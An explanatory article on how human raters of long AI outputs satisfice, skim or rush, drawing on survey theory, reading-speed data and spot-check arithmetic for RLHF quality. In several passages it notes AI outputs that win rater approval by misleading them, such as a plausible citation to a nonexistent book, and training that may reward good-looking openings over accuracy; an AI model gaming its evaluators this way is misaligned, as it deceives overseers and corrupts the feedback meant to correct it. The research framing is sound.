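# Satisficing and careless rating of long AI outputs

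## What raters of long model outputs are asked to do

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, rely on people to judge which outputs are good. These people, called raters, may be paid or volunteers, and they compare model outputs, score them or check them for mistakes. The outputs are often long. An answer can fill several pages, a program can run to hundreds of lines, and many models also produce a reasoning trace, the working text that comes before the final answer. Judging this material properly means reading it, which takes more time than some raters have and more effort than others want to spend. People in that position tend to give an answer that seems good enough without doing the work a careful answer would take, which survey researchers call satisficing. It is still unclear how well this idea fits raters of AI outputs, partly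 because a bad rating can have several causes and most datasets include only the rating.

### The rating tasks

The most common task is to read a prompt and two responses to it, then mark the better response. The two responses and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. Projects differ in the answers they allow. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read pairs of short stories and had to pick one from each pair, with no ties allowed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave participants five options, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six options with no midpoint, plus a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid.

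For that last project, more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of responses. Under its guidelines, a rater also scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness, and ticks any of twelve boxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information, missing information or a contradiction. Raters may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. A rater who follows the guidelines fully gives ten scores per pair, considers 24 boxes and writes at least 110 words of reasons.

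In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters chose between two responses and also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in each, saying why. On average, they disliked 4.7 passages per response and liked 0.5.

Commercial work mixes these forms. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, citing September 2026 reporting by the news site 404 Media, OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize in one sentence what the user wanted, and compare four ChatGPT answers. They score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their choice in writing.

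Public leaderboards rely on unpaid volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, which made the format popular, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes without having to give a reason.

### How ratings train models and rank them

Developers mostly use preference pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For pairwise choices, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's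 scores for the two responses. Fitting adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Rankings of whole systems use the same formula with one strength number per system, which is called the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, express the same model on a different scale. CH-Wang and colleagues used them to rank seven models from 263 comparisons by four raters. Their best model scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary preference pairs scored 1465, so the best model would be expected to win about 73% of direct comparisons between the two.

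Neither formula has a term for whether the rater read the responses. Votes cast at random pull every win rate toward one half, which shrinks the gap between the systems but doesn't change their order. If careful raters would prefer A 70% of the time and one vote in five is a coin flip, the observed rate is 66%. Raters who rely on something visible, such as length or neat formatting, however, all err in the same direction, so collecting more votes doesn't cancel their errors.

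### Terms for careless work

Satisficing is the broadest of the terms below, and survey researchers distinguish milder and stronger forms of it. A rater satisfices when she notices that one answer looks well organised, decides that this is probably enough to judge by, and votes for it.

*Careless responding* is answering with little regard to an item's content, whatever the motive. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, relaying 404 Media, describes a clear case: a contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted to giving "zero attention" to some results and choosing at random. The contractor also sometimes picked the worst output on purpose, which is sabotage rather than carelessness because finding the worst output takes some attention.

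*Skimming* is reading only part of a text, or reading it too fast to take in its claims. A rater might read only the headings and first paragraph of a 900-word answer, for example. In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study in which people compared coding answers on seven dimensions, several participants said they had sometimes skimmed especially long responses and relied on rules of thumb.

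*Speeding* is answering faster than the rater could have read the material, such as voting forty seconds after two long answers appear. *Straightlining* is giving the same or nearly the same score to different items or attributes, such as giving every response a 4 for correctness, clarity and helpfulness. Both terms describe patterns in the data without explaining why the rater produced them.

### How long one item takes to read

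The reading burden of an item is the amount and difficulty of the text a rater must read to judge it properly. An item with a 100-word prompt and two 900-word responses contains 1,900 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, the item takes about eight minutes to read, before the rater checks any facts or gives any scores. With four responses, as in the OpenAI task, it takes more than fifteen.

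| Speed (words per minute) | Prompt and two responses (1,900 words) | Prompt and four responses (3,700 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 175, slow end of the usual adult range | 10.9 min | 21.1 min |
| 238, average | 8.0 min | 15.5 min |
| 300, fast end of the usual range | 6.3 min | 12.3 min |
| 450, older estimate for skimming | 4.2 min | 8.2 min |
| 650, older estimate for scanning for a word | 2.9 min | 5.7 min |

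The two fastest speeds come from Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews. Brysbaert doubts Carver's idea that readers shift between distinct speeds and accepts only the difference between reading and scanning, so the skimming row is a rough guide at best.

Eight minutes is probably an underestimate for a rater who does the job properly, because people read more slowly when they are looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes two older tests in which students marked a word that spoiled each paragraph of college-level text. They read about 212 words a minute on one test and 130 to 154 on the other. At those speeds, the 1,900-word item would take about nine to fifteen minutes. Spotting an odd word is much easier than spotting a false claim. Many raters in an international workforce also read in a second language, which is slower.

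Brysbaert cites work showing that nobody reads faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding. So even the fastest rater can't have read this item in full if they voted in under two minutes.

### How long raters take

Some items are shorter. The responses in the HelpSteer3 data, which came from models popular in August 2024, average 1,695 characters, or roughly 280 words. With the average conversation that precedes them, an item comes to about 1,000 words and takes a little over four minutes to read. A 900-word response is about three standard deviations above the average response length, so the few very long responses in such a dataset are the ones that strain a rater's time.

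The published times look adequate for short items and tight for long ones. In the short-story study, the two stories in a pair totaled about 1,000 words, which takes just under four minutes to read at Brysbaert's 260 words a minute for fiction. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, which leaves over a minute for the six choices each rater had to make. But individual raters' medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and the fastest rater would have had to read at more than 550 words a minute even without spending any time on the choices.

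In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, after outliers were dropped. At average reading speed, that is enough time for about 1,660 words, which is less than two 900-word responses. When raters also had to highlight passages, the time rose to only 455 seconds. The extra 36 seconds come to under four seconds for each of some ten passages, so raters must have done most of the highlighting while they read. The researchers explain the small increase by saying that comparing the two responses already required careful reading.

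*JudgmentBench* (2026) has the most generous time allowance. It had 51 lawyers either score legal work against a rubric or compare it in pairs, and encouraged them to spend no more than twenty minutes on each evaluation. They spent 242 hours on roughly 3,000 scores and comparisons, which is just under five minutes each if each counts as one evaluation. Carelessness doesn't explain all of that speed, because each lawyer who compared pairs saw all three pairings of the same three outputs, and so saw every output twice.

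Commercial time limits are known mainly from individual workers' accounts. A rater on Google's Gemini told the Guardian that her time per task had been cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response, sometimes more; casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the report. If a task had two responses of that length, reading them would take about four of the 15 minutes. Reading two 900-word responses would take about eight, leaving seven for all the checking, scoring and writing. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, described a client that cut the time per task sharply and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. In 2023, raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors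 say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A rater can read about 700 words in that time.

### Four causes of a wrong rating

Suppose response A is correct throughout, response B gives a false date in its sixth paragraph, and a rater marks B as slightly better. The dataset would contain the same rating whether the cause was low effort, too little time, too little knowledge, or an output that misleads a careful reader. The rater may have had twenty minutes but stopped after B's second paragraph because it already looked fine. They may have been reading steadily when the timer ran out. They may have read every word but known nothing about the period, and so had no reason to doubt the date. Or they may have read every word and known the period fairly well, but accepted the date because B supported it with a plausible citation to a book that doesn't exist.

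Casper and colleagues group these problems a little differently. They treat limits on time, attention and care as one problem, which better methods could reduce. They class tasks beyond the rater's ability and outputs that win approval by misleading people as fundamental problems, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully solve them. As evidence of raters' limited ability, they cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

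Lack of time and lack of effort also seem worth separating, because they have different remedies. A longer time limit does nothing about a contractor who clicks at random, and a bonus for careful work does little if the screen closes after three minutes. In practice the two problems overlap. Casper and colleagues point out that raters often earn a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners, and a worker who loses pay for exceeding the time limit has a good reason to skim. Whether to call that low effort or too little time is partly a matter of taste, but the employer is the one who can change it.

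Disagreement between raters doesn't reveal its cause either, and some of it isn't error. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from real differences in judgment on subjective tasks. They add that long or complex tasks raise the risk of errors from fatigue. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, agreement between human raters was about 94% on the original prompts and 40% on versions personalised for an imagined user, with a wide spread between pairs of raters. Skimming could account for some of that drop, as could the difficulty of judging on behalf of someone else. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. That result would be expected from careless raters, but also from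 careful ones who found the two responses about equally good.

The fast reader in the short-story study shows how hard the sorting can be, even for researchers who try. The researchers kept this rater's data because the person was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the person out moved the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The first reason has some force, but the second has very little. The seven raters together preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, so removing one who had flipped a coin on every pair would move that figure by about 0.9 points, well inside the range the researchers found reassuring.

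Evidence about raters is therefore most useful when it distinguishes the four causes, which votes alone can almost never do. Researchers can use records of what was on a rater's screen to tell that a passage went unread, but not why. Experiments work better when they change one thing at a time: the time allowed, the pay for accuracy, the raters' expertise, or how an answer with the same content is presented.

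## The survey theory of satisficing, and how it applies to raters

Survey researchers were studying low-effort answers decades before anyone rated a chatbot's replies. They took the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, who described in the 1950s how people choose when finding the best option would take too much time or effort. They decide what would be acceptable, look at the options one after another, and take the first that qualifies. Simon thought this was often sensible because searching itself takes time and effort. For example, a house buyer who insists on seeing every house in the city will probably regret it.

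Unlike the house buyer, who has to live in the house, survey respondents and most raters don't bear the consequences of their answers. An answer that is good enough for them can fall well short of what the researcher or the AI company needs, which is why survey researchers treat satisficing as a source of error.

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, brought the idea of satisficing into survey research to explain why people's choices depend on the order of the options in a survey. In 1991 Krosnick expanded it into a general theory of how people answer questions that take substantial mental effort.

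### Four steps to an answer

To say that someone cut corners, a researcher needs an account of the full task, usually one with four steps. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes how a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and picks the answer option that fits it best. The respondent may also adjust the answer to stay consistent with earlier ones or to sound respectable.

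Even people who answer honestly retrieve only some of their beliefs about an issue such as abortion when an interviewer asks about it, and these tend to be the ones that come to mind most easily. People who know and care little about an issue may retrieve almost nothing and rely on surface cues, such as how attractive or credible the source of a message seems.

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, distinguishes two grades of satisficing by how respondents carry out these steps. In weak satisficing, respondents carry out all four, but think less about what the question means, search memory less fully and choose an option less precisely. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment. They read the question superficially and look in its wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to pick and defend, or choose arbitrarily if they find none. Both grades lie on a scale from full effort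 to almost none, and many answers fall somewhere in between.

### When people satisfice

In Krosnick's theory, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Confusing wording, questions that require difficult recall, distractions and an interviewer who talks too fast all make the task harder. Ability means skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on whether the person enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and believes the survey will be useful, and it fades with fatigue.

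Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a 2019 review written with three colleagues, gives the formula that Krosnick proposed:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The three a's are weights for how much each condition matters. Nothing in the formula keeps p below 1, so p can't be a literal probability. But the conditions multiply, so the effect of one depends on the others, which a plain list of three conditions would not imply. Suppose all the weights are 1 and difficulty divided by ability is 0.8 for a hard item and 0.2 for an easy one. Doubling motivation from 1 to 2 lowers p from 0.8 to 0.4 on the hard item and from 0.2 to 0.1 on the easy one, so the extra motivation reduces p four times as much on the hard item.

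Krosnick's 1991 paper lists six things a satisficing respondent might do:

- choose the first option that seems reasonable
- agree with whatever statement the question makes
- endorse the status quo
- give the same rating to different things
- say "don't know" instead of giving an opinion
- pick at random

Survey researchers usually class choosing the first reasonable option and agreeing with statements as weak satisficing, and the other four behaviors as strong. In Krosnick's later review, agreement can be weak, if a person runs out of energy before thinking of reasons to disagree, or strong, if they agree to be polite without considering the statement.

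### How the theory did on survey respondents

The theory was best at explaining order effects. Older studies had found that people sometimes favoured options early in a list, sometimes late ones, and sometimes neither. Krosnick reasoned that people reading a list start at the top and look for reasons in favour of each option. They usually find a reason, because researchers tend to list only reasonable options, so a tired reader stops early. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the last options are freshest in memory and get the most thought. Krosnick sorted the studies by whether the list was written or spoken. Among studies with a written list of separate choices, all those that found an order effect found an advantage for early options. Nearly all the studies with spoken lists found an advantage for late options.

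The conditions mostly had the expected effects too. Order effects were stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and an early study found that these effects grew as questions got harder and respondents got tired. The habit of agreeing was also more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, on difficult questions, and when respondents were tired. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Less educated people and people near the end of a questionnaire were more likely to give everything the same rating.

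Other predictions failed. People who thought a topic unimportant, or who were unsure of their opinion, were no more prone to order effects or to agreeing than others. This counts against the theory, which treats personal importance as a source of motivation. On rating scales, early options gained no extra advantage late in a questionnaire or when interviewers read faster. The evidence on length, which matters most for raters, is thin and mixed. One study found no link between the number of words in a question and the size of its order effects, while a much older one found larger effects in questions with more words and harder words. Both studied survey questions, which are a few sentences long at most.

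Roberts and her colleagues later looked at 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 studies that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. But some of those effects were the opposite of what the theory predicts. For order effects, 22 studies reported a result that fitted the theory and 6 reported the opposite. The split was 24 to 8 for "don't know" answers, but much closer for agreeing with statements (8 to 6), straightlining (giving the same rating to everything, 15 to 12), and speeding (10 to 8). Someone looking for careless raters would probably check for straightlining and speeding first.

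The evidence that the conditions multiply, as they do in the formula, is weaker than the evidence for each condition separately. Of the 64 studies that measured more than one condition, only half reported a significant interaction between them. These counts are also somewhat uncertain, because journals prefer to publish positive results and because two people coding the same study agreed only two-thirds of the time, before resolving disagreements, on whether it had measured motivation.

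### The same answers for other reasons

Nearly all this research infers satisficing from patterns in the answers. The obvious check is to ask people how hard they tried, but only three of the 141 studies used self-reported effort as a predictor. Education was the most common stand-in for ability, but it also correlates with many other things, including how much a person knows about the topic.

Each pattern has competing explanations. Psychologists have mostly attributed the habit of agreeing to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference towards a higher-status interviewer. Krosnick made a good point that neither explains why agreeing increases with fatigue and difficulty, but both could also contribute. Roberts and her colleagues suspect that cultural differences in agreeing help explain the mixed results they found. People also say "don't know" because they are torn, or because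 the question confused them.

A study of the 2012 US presidential election shows how easily low effort is confused with ignorance. In *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response*, Atkeson and Adams identified satisficers by whether people gave the same answer when placing themselves, both presidential candidates and both parties on a scale from liberal to conservative. After statistical controls, the strongest satisficers did not differ reliably from other people in their own views on abortion, which Atkeson and Adams count as an easy question. But they differed on where the candidates stood. About 46% of them thought Barack Obama wanted abortion always to be available as a personal choice, compared with 66% of everyone else.

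Atkeson and Adams conclude that satisficers have different opinions only on hard questions. But a person who puts Obama and Mitt Romney at the same point on the scale may have tried hard but known little about politics, and would then get Obama's view on abortion wrong for the same reason. The researchers controlled for education and strength of partisanship, but not for political knowledge.

Another difficulty is that researchers rarely treat a failed prediction as evidence against the theory. When they find no sign of satisficing where the theory predicts it, they tend to conclude that their respondents weren't satisficing. Roberts and her colleagues found little interest in trying to disprove the theory or test it against a rival.

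### From respondents to raters

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to people who label text. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, they started from survey findings on satisficing and tested whether the layout of a labelling task would change the labels. They had 917 online workers mark 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. Workers who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language marked 54.4% as offensive, compared with 59.0% for workers who did the two in the opposite order. The version with both questions on a single screen took the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language.

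Kern and colleagues suggest that tired workers may have done worse on the second batch, as the theory would predict. Because the workers were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that task design changes labels. It is weaker evidence about effort, because tweets take seconds to read and, without agreed correct labels, nobody can tell which version of the task workers did more carefully.

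The table translates the theory for a rater comparing two long responses, starting with the four steps and then covering Krosnick's six strategies.

| In the theory | Survey respondent | Rater comparing two long responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Step:** understand | Works out what the question means | Reads the prompt and guidelines and works out what a good response needs. With less effort, misses a condition in the prompt |
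| **Step:** retrieve | Searches memory for relevant beliefs | Reads both responses and recalls or looks up facts to check them. With less effort, reads the openings and checks nothing |
| **Step:** judge | Combines the beliefs into an opinion | Weighs each response's faults and merits. With less effort, lets one memorable fault decide |
| **Step:** report | Picks the closest option | Picks a point on the scale and gives reasons. With less effort, writes reasons that would suit any pair |
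| **Strategy:** take the first reasonable option | Ticks something near the top of the list | Likes the first response and marks it as better after a glance at the second |
| **Strategy:** agree | Agrees with a statement whatever it is | Accepts a response's claims as true, or confirms that it is correct without checking |
| **Strategy:** endorse the status quo | Prefers to leave a policy as it is | Has no close equivalent. The nearest is leaving a pre-filled label unchanged |
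| **Strategy:** rate everything the same | Calls every value "very important" | Straightlines, with one score for every attribute |
| **Strategy:** say "don't know" | Declines to give an opinion | Chooses "about the same" |
| **Strategy:** pick at random | Flips a mental coin | Votes without reading |

The strategies would do different kinds of damage. If a project randomizes the order of the responses, raters who habitually choose the first one only add random votes, which favour no model. Accepting claims unchecked is worse, because it helps whichever model makes more false claims that sound good.

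The list also omits choosing the response that looks better, which seems the most worrying habit for raters. Krosnick did expect strong satisficers to search the question for a cue, but a survey option such as "unemployment" or "inflation" offers very few. A 900-word response offers more, through its headings, citations, confident tone and length. The uninvolved people Tourangeau and Rasinski describe, who judge a message by its source, are probably a better model for this habit than anything on Krosnick's list.

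### Where the fit is loose

Survey researchers usually cannot check whether a reported opinion is accurate. If a woman says she favours a tax, no record exists of what she really thinks, so they must look for signs of low effort across many people's answers. Some ratings of AI outputs can be checked, because an output that gives the wrong date for a battle is wrong whatever the rater thinks. Researchers can plant such errors and count how many raters catch them, which is a more direct test than most surveys allow. But when raters choose the better of two poems, their opinion is what is being measured, so researchers again have nothing to check it against.

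Another difference is that survey respondents search their memories, which no one can observe, while a rater's material is on the screen and takes longer to read with every added paragraph. Researchers can see some of the skipping, for example when a rater never scrolls down. The distinction between weak and strong satisficing is also less clear for raters. A rater may read response A carefully and not open response B, which is full effort on only half of the question. Raters still rely on memory, because by the end of the second response they are comparing it with what they remember of the first. Krosnick thought that in surveys, thoughts about early options could start to interfere with later ones after only one or two options, and those options were a few words long.

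Krosnick uses "motivation" to mean the wish to answer well, and he doesn't list wages among its sources. A rater who earns $3 per item makes $15 an hour if she spends twelve minutes on each, and $36 if she spends five. If she badly needs the money, she is highly motivated to work fast. Some people answer surveys for money too, so raters differ from survey respondents only in degree. Volunteers on a public leaderboard have less reason to hurry, and they may at least care about the answer because they wrote the prompt themselves. Accountability also seems to help. People agreed with statements less often in face-to-face interviews than on the telephone, presumably because they felt more answerable for what they said.

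The last difference is that survey researchers try to write neutral options, whereas developers train models to win raters' approval. In Krosnick's theory, more effort brings a person closer to a valid answer. That may not hold for raters of AI outputs, because an invented citation can mislead only those who read far enough to see it.

### The rival account: no preference to report

Everything so far assumes that a rater who tried hard enough would have a real preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. They draw on another line of survey research, which began in 1964 when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person seems to have answered without having an opinion. Zaller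 and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people answer political questions using whatever ideas come to mind at that moment.

An experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski shows how this can happen. They asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the US Congress. Support was 12.5% when the question followed neutral ones and 27.5% when it came straight after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people guessed that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. Trying harder wouldn't have told them what was in the bill. The effect went away when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more clearly worded question about another unfamiliar issue.

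Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it, such as a score for a routine greeting, and they would discard it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the rater builds on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, a neutral reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model can look balanced one day and evasive the next. For these ratings, they would ask better questions. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it, and they would repair the task or screen the raters. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, and only ratings of this kind should go into training as they are.

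Raters can also interpret the same word differently, and more effort could make this problem worse. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If both work carefully and answer consistently, their disagreement will look like a difference in values, even though it comes from how they interpret the word.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their results, because raters were inconsistent even when they passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content, which random clicking wouldn't produce. This is good evidence against raters reading nothing, but much weaker evidence against weak satisficing, since a rater who skims can pass an attention check, get the obvious items right, and be swayed by surface wording. Some of their examples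 are hard to explain by skimming, though. One rater scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it was short enough to read in full.

Their main test also has a gap because it looks for inconsistency. A rater who always votes for the longer response is perfectly consistent and will pass, and the scores would not show that the rater had ignored the content.

The two accounts mostly apply to different items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that a rater who picks A three times out of four is showing a weak preference that developers can use. They are concerned with harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value, not with whether a program runs or a date is right. On those factual items, a lack of effort, time or knowledge explains unreliable ratings much better than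 a lack of opinion does.

### What each account predicts

The accounts come apart when something about the job changes. These predictions follow from the two theories and are not findings about raters.

| Change | If raters are satisficing | If raters are making up preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Responses get longer | More skimming, more missed errors and more reliance on looks | Little change if the substance is the same, though extra text gives raters more things to seize on |
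| A bonus for accuracy | Better ratings, with the biggest gains on hard items | No gain on matters of taste, where raters may start guessing what the employer wants |
| Higher flat pay per item | Little change, unless raters work harder to keep the job | Little change |
| More time per item | Better ratings if time was short, otherwise raters finish early | More thought, but answers that still change from one day to the next |
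| Clearer criteria | Some improvement, because the task gets easier | The largest improvement |

The row on time has two outcomes because Krosnick counts a rushed pace as part of task difficulty, so his theory predicts that even a willing rater will satisfice when time is short.

An experiment could separate the accounts by offering a random half of the raters a bonus for accuracy and showing all the raters some of the same pairs again a week later. Some pairs would need to contain a planted factual error, and others would need to differ only in matters of taste. If low effort is the main problem, the raters offered the bonus should catch more of the planted errors. They should also repeat their own choices more often on matters of taste, unless the other raters were already consistent because they followed a fixed habit, such as choosing the longer response. If the raters never had preferences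 on matters of taste, the bonus might still help them catch errors, but on the taste pairs it would make their answers slower and no more stable.

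## Why checking part of an answer tells less as the answer grows

Raters would miss errors in long answers even if they all worked hard. A careful rater has limited time, and looking up one date or citation can take several minutes. She can therefore check only some of the claims in a long answer, and the number she checks is her verification budget. If the answer gets longer but her budget stays the same, she checks a smaller share of the claims, so finding no errors is weaker evidence that the whole answer is correct.

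### The chance of missing every error

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work this out with a simple model. An answer contains n claims. A reliable answer has no false or unsupported claims, and an unreliable one has f of them. The checker picks b claims at random, judges each one correctly, and passes the answer if she finds nothing wrong. An unreliable answer passes only if all her picks come from the n − f true claims, so its chance of passing is

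q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them false, and the checker examines five. There are 252 ways to choose five claims from ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight true ones, so she misses both errors 56 times in 252, or 22% of the time.

Let p be the chance that an answer is reliable before the rater checks it, and q the chance that an unreliable answer passes. A reliable answer always passes, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an answer is reliable once it has passed is p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 0.5, this is 0.82 for the ten-claim answer. The table covers longer answers, still with two errors and five checks.

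| Claims in the answer | Chance of missing both errors | Chance that a passed answer is reliable | Checks needed to reach 0.8 | Checks needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

For an 80-claim answer, five clean checks raise the checker's probability that the answer is good only from 0.50 to 0.53. The probability she needs before accepting depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad answer does twice as much harm as accepting a good one does good, she should accept only above 0.67. Five clean checks are enough to pass that threshold for a ten-claim answer but not quite enough for a 20-claim one.

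The last two columns grow about in proportion to the length of the answer. The chance of missing any one error is 1 − b/n, so the checker must examine the same share of a longer answer's claims to keep the same confidence. Bańka and Chudziak give a general rule, b ≈ (n/f) × ln(1/q₀), where q₀ is the acceptable chance of missing every error. The rule is accurate only when the checker examines a small share of the answer. For two errors in 80 claims and a q₀ of 25%, it gives 55 checks, but the exact number is 40.

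Here, an answer is reliable only if it contains no false claims. But a reader who wants a rough overview may be happy with two errors in 80 claims, which is a better record than two in ten. The model fits best where a single false claim can do serious harm, such as a wrong dose in medical advice.

### Tests on labelled claims

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on answers they assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. They mixed a few bad claims in with supported ones, built 1,000 answers for each setting, and drew 20 random samples of claims to check from each answer. On FEVEROUS, with two bad claims and five claims checked, unreliable answers passed 22.0% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88.0% when they had 80. Results on FEVER were nearly the same. With five bad claims among 80, checking ten claims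 instead of three cut the pass rate of unreliable answers only from 82% to 50%.

These tests confirm little beyond the arithmetic. They used labels to check the answers, so the checker never made a mistake, and no AI model wrote the answers.

In a variation where bad claims made up a fifth of the answer at every length, the chance that a passed answer was reliable fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. Five random picks from an 80-claim answer with 16 bad claims include at least one bad claim about two times in three. The steep decline in the table therefore depends on the extra claims being true.

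### Whether longer answers contain more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software split each response into individual facts and searched Wikipedia, then Google results, for support. In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

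In the biographies, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5% while the text became five times as long. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word biographies contain between eight and nine times as many errors, which means errors grew faster than length. Some of the rise may come from the method, because longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and the software counts a true detail as an error if it can't find support for it. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 89% of facts.

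More errors make a spot check more likely to find one. But Bańka and Chudziak start from even odds at every length, which is hard to believe if each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose 3% of claims are false, independently of one another, which is about the rate Zhao and colleagues found in their 500-word texts on other subjects. A ten-claim answer then has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and an 80-claim answer has a 9% chance. Checking five claims and finding them all true raises these chances to 86% and 10%. Answers with 80 claims are not extreme, since GPT-4o's biographies in one of the experiments averaged about 60 facts after the first sentence.

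Zhao and colleagues also looked for the reason. Early errors did little to cause later ones, and GPT-4o wrote about a person's career just as accurately after a long passage on another topic as after a short one. But the error rate was two to three percentage points higher in 400 words on one topic than in 400 words split between two. They conclude that the model runs out of details it can produce reliably and fills the remaining space with less reliable ones.

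Answers can also grow longer by adding material that is easy to get right. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while the wordiest model averaged about 2,320. Most of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed legal points. An answer like this is closer to the case in the table, with a few errors among many safe claims, so it is harder to spot-check.

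A long answer is not in itself a sign of error, either. Models that wrote longer answers in that test tended to score higher, apparently because they were more capable, although the second-best model wrote some of the shortest answers. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests whether models correct false statements in high-risk fields, answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate than those of 400 to 800.

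### Why reading from the top is different

The checker in the model picks claims at random, whereas a person usually starts at the beginning and stops partway through. The first five claims would be as good a sample as any other five if errors were equally likely everywhere. But in GPT-4o's biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence had support, compared with 90.8% of the facts after it.

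Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar pattern in summaries of long documents. They split each summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1. With the longest source documents, Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. One of the four models, from Mistral, often scored lowest near the start instead. All four are small or old by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

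*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates another advantage of picking at random with an AI-written conference schedule. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and checks one at random. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1% chance of exposing the problem, however the AI defends the schedule. Always checking the top of the list gives no such guarantee. Similarly, if raters read only the openings of answers, training on their votes risks rewarding good openings.

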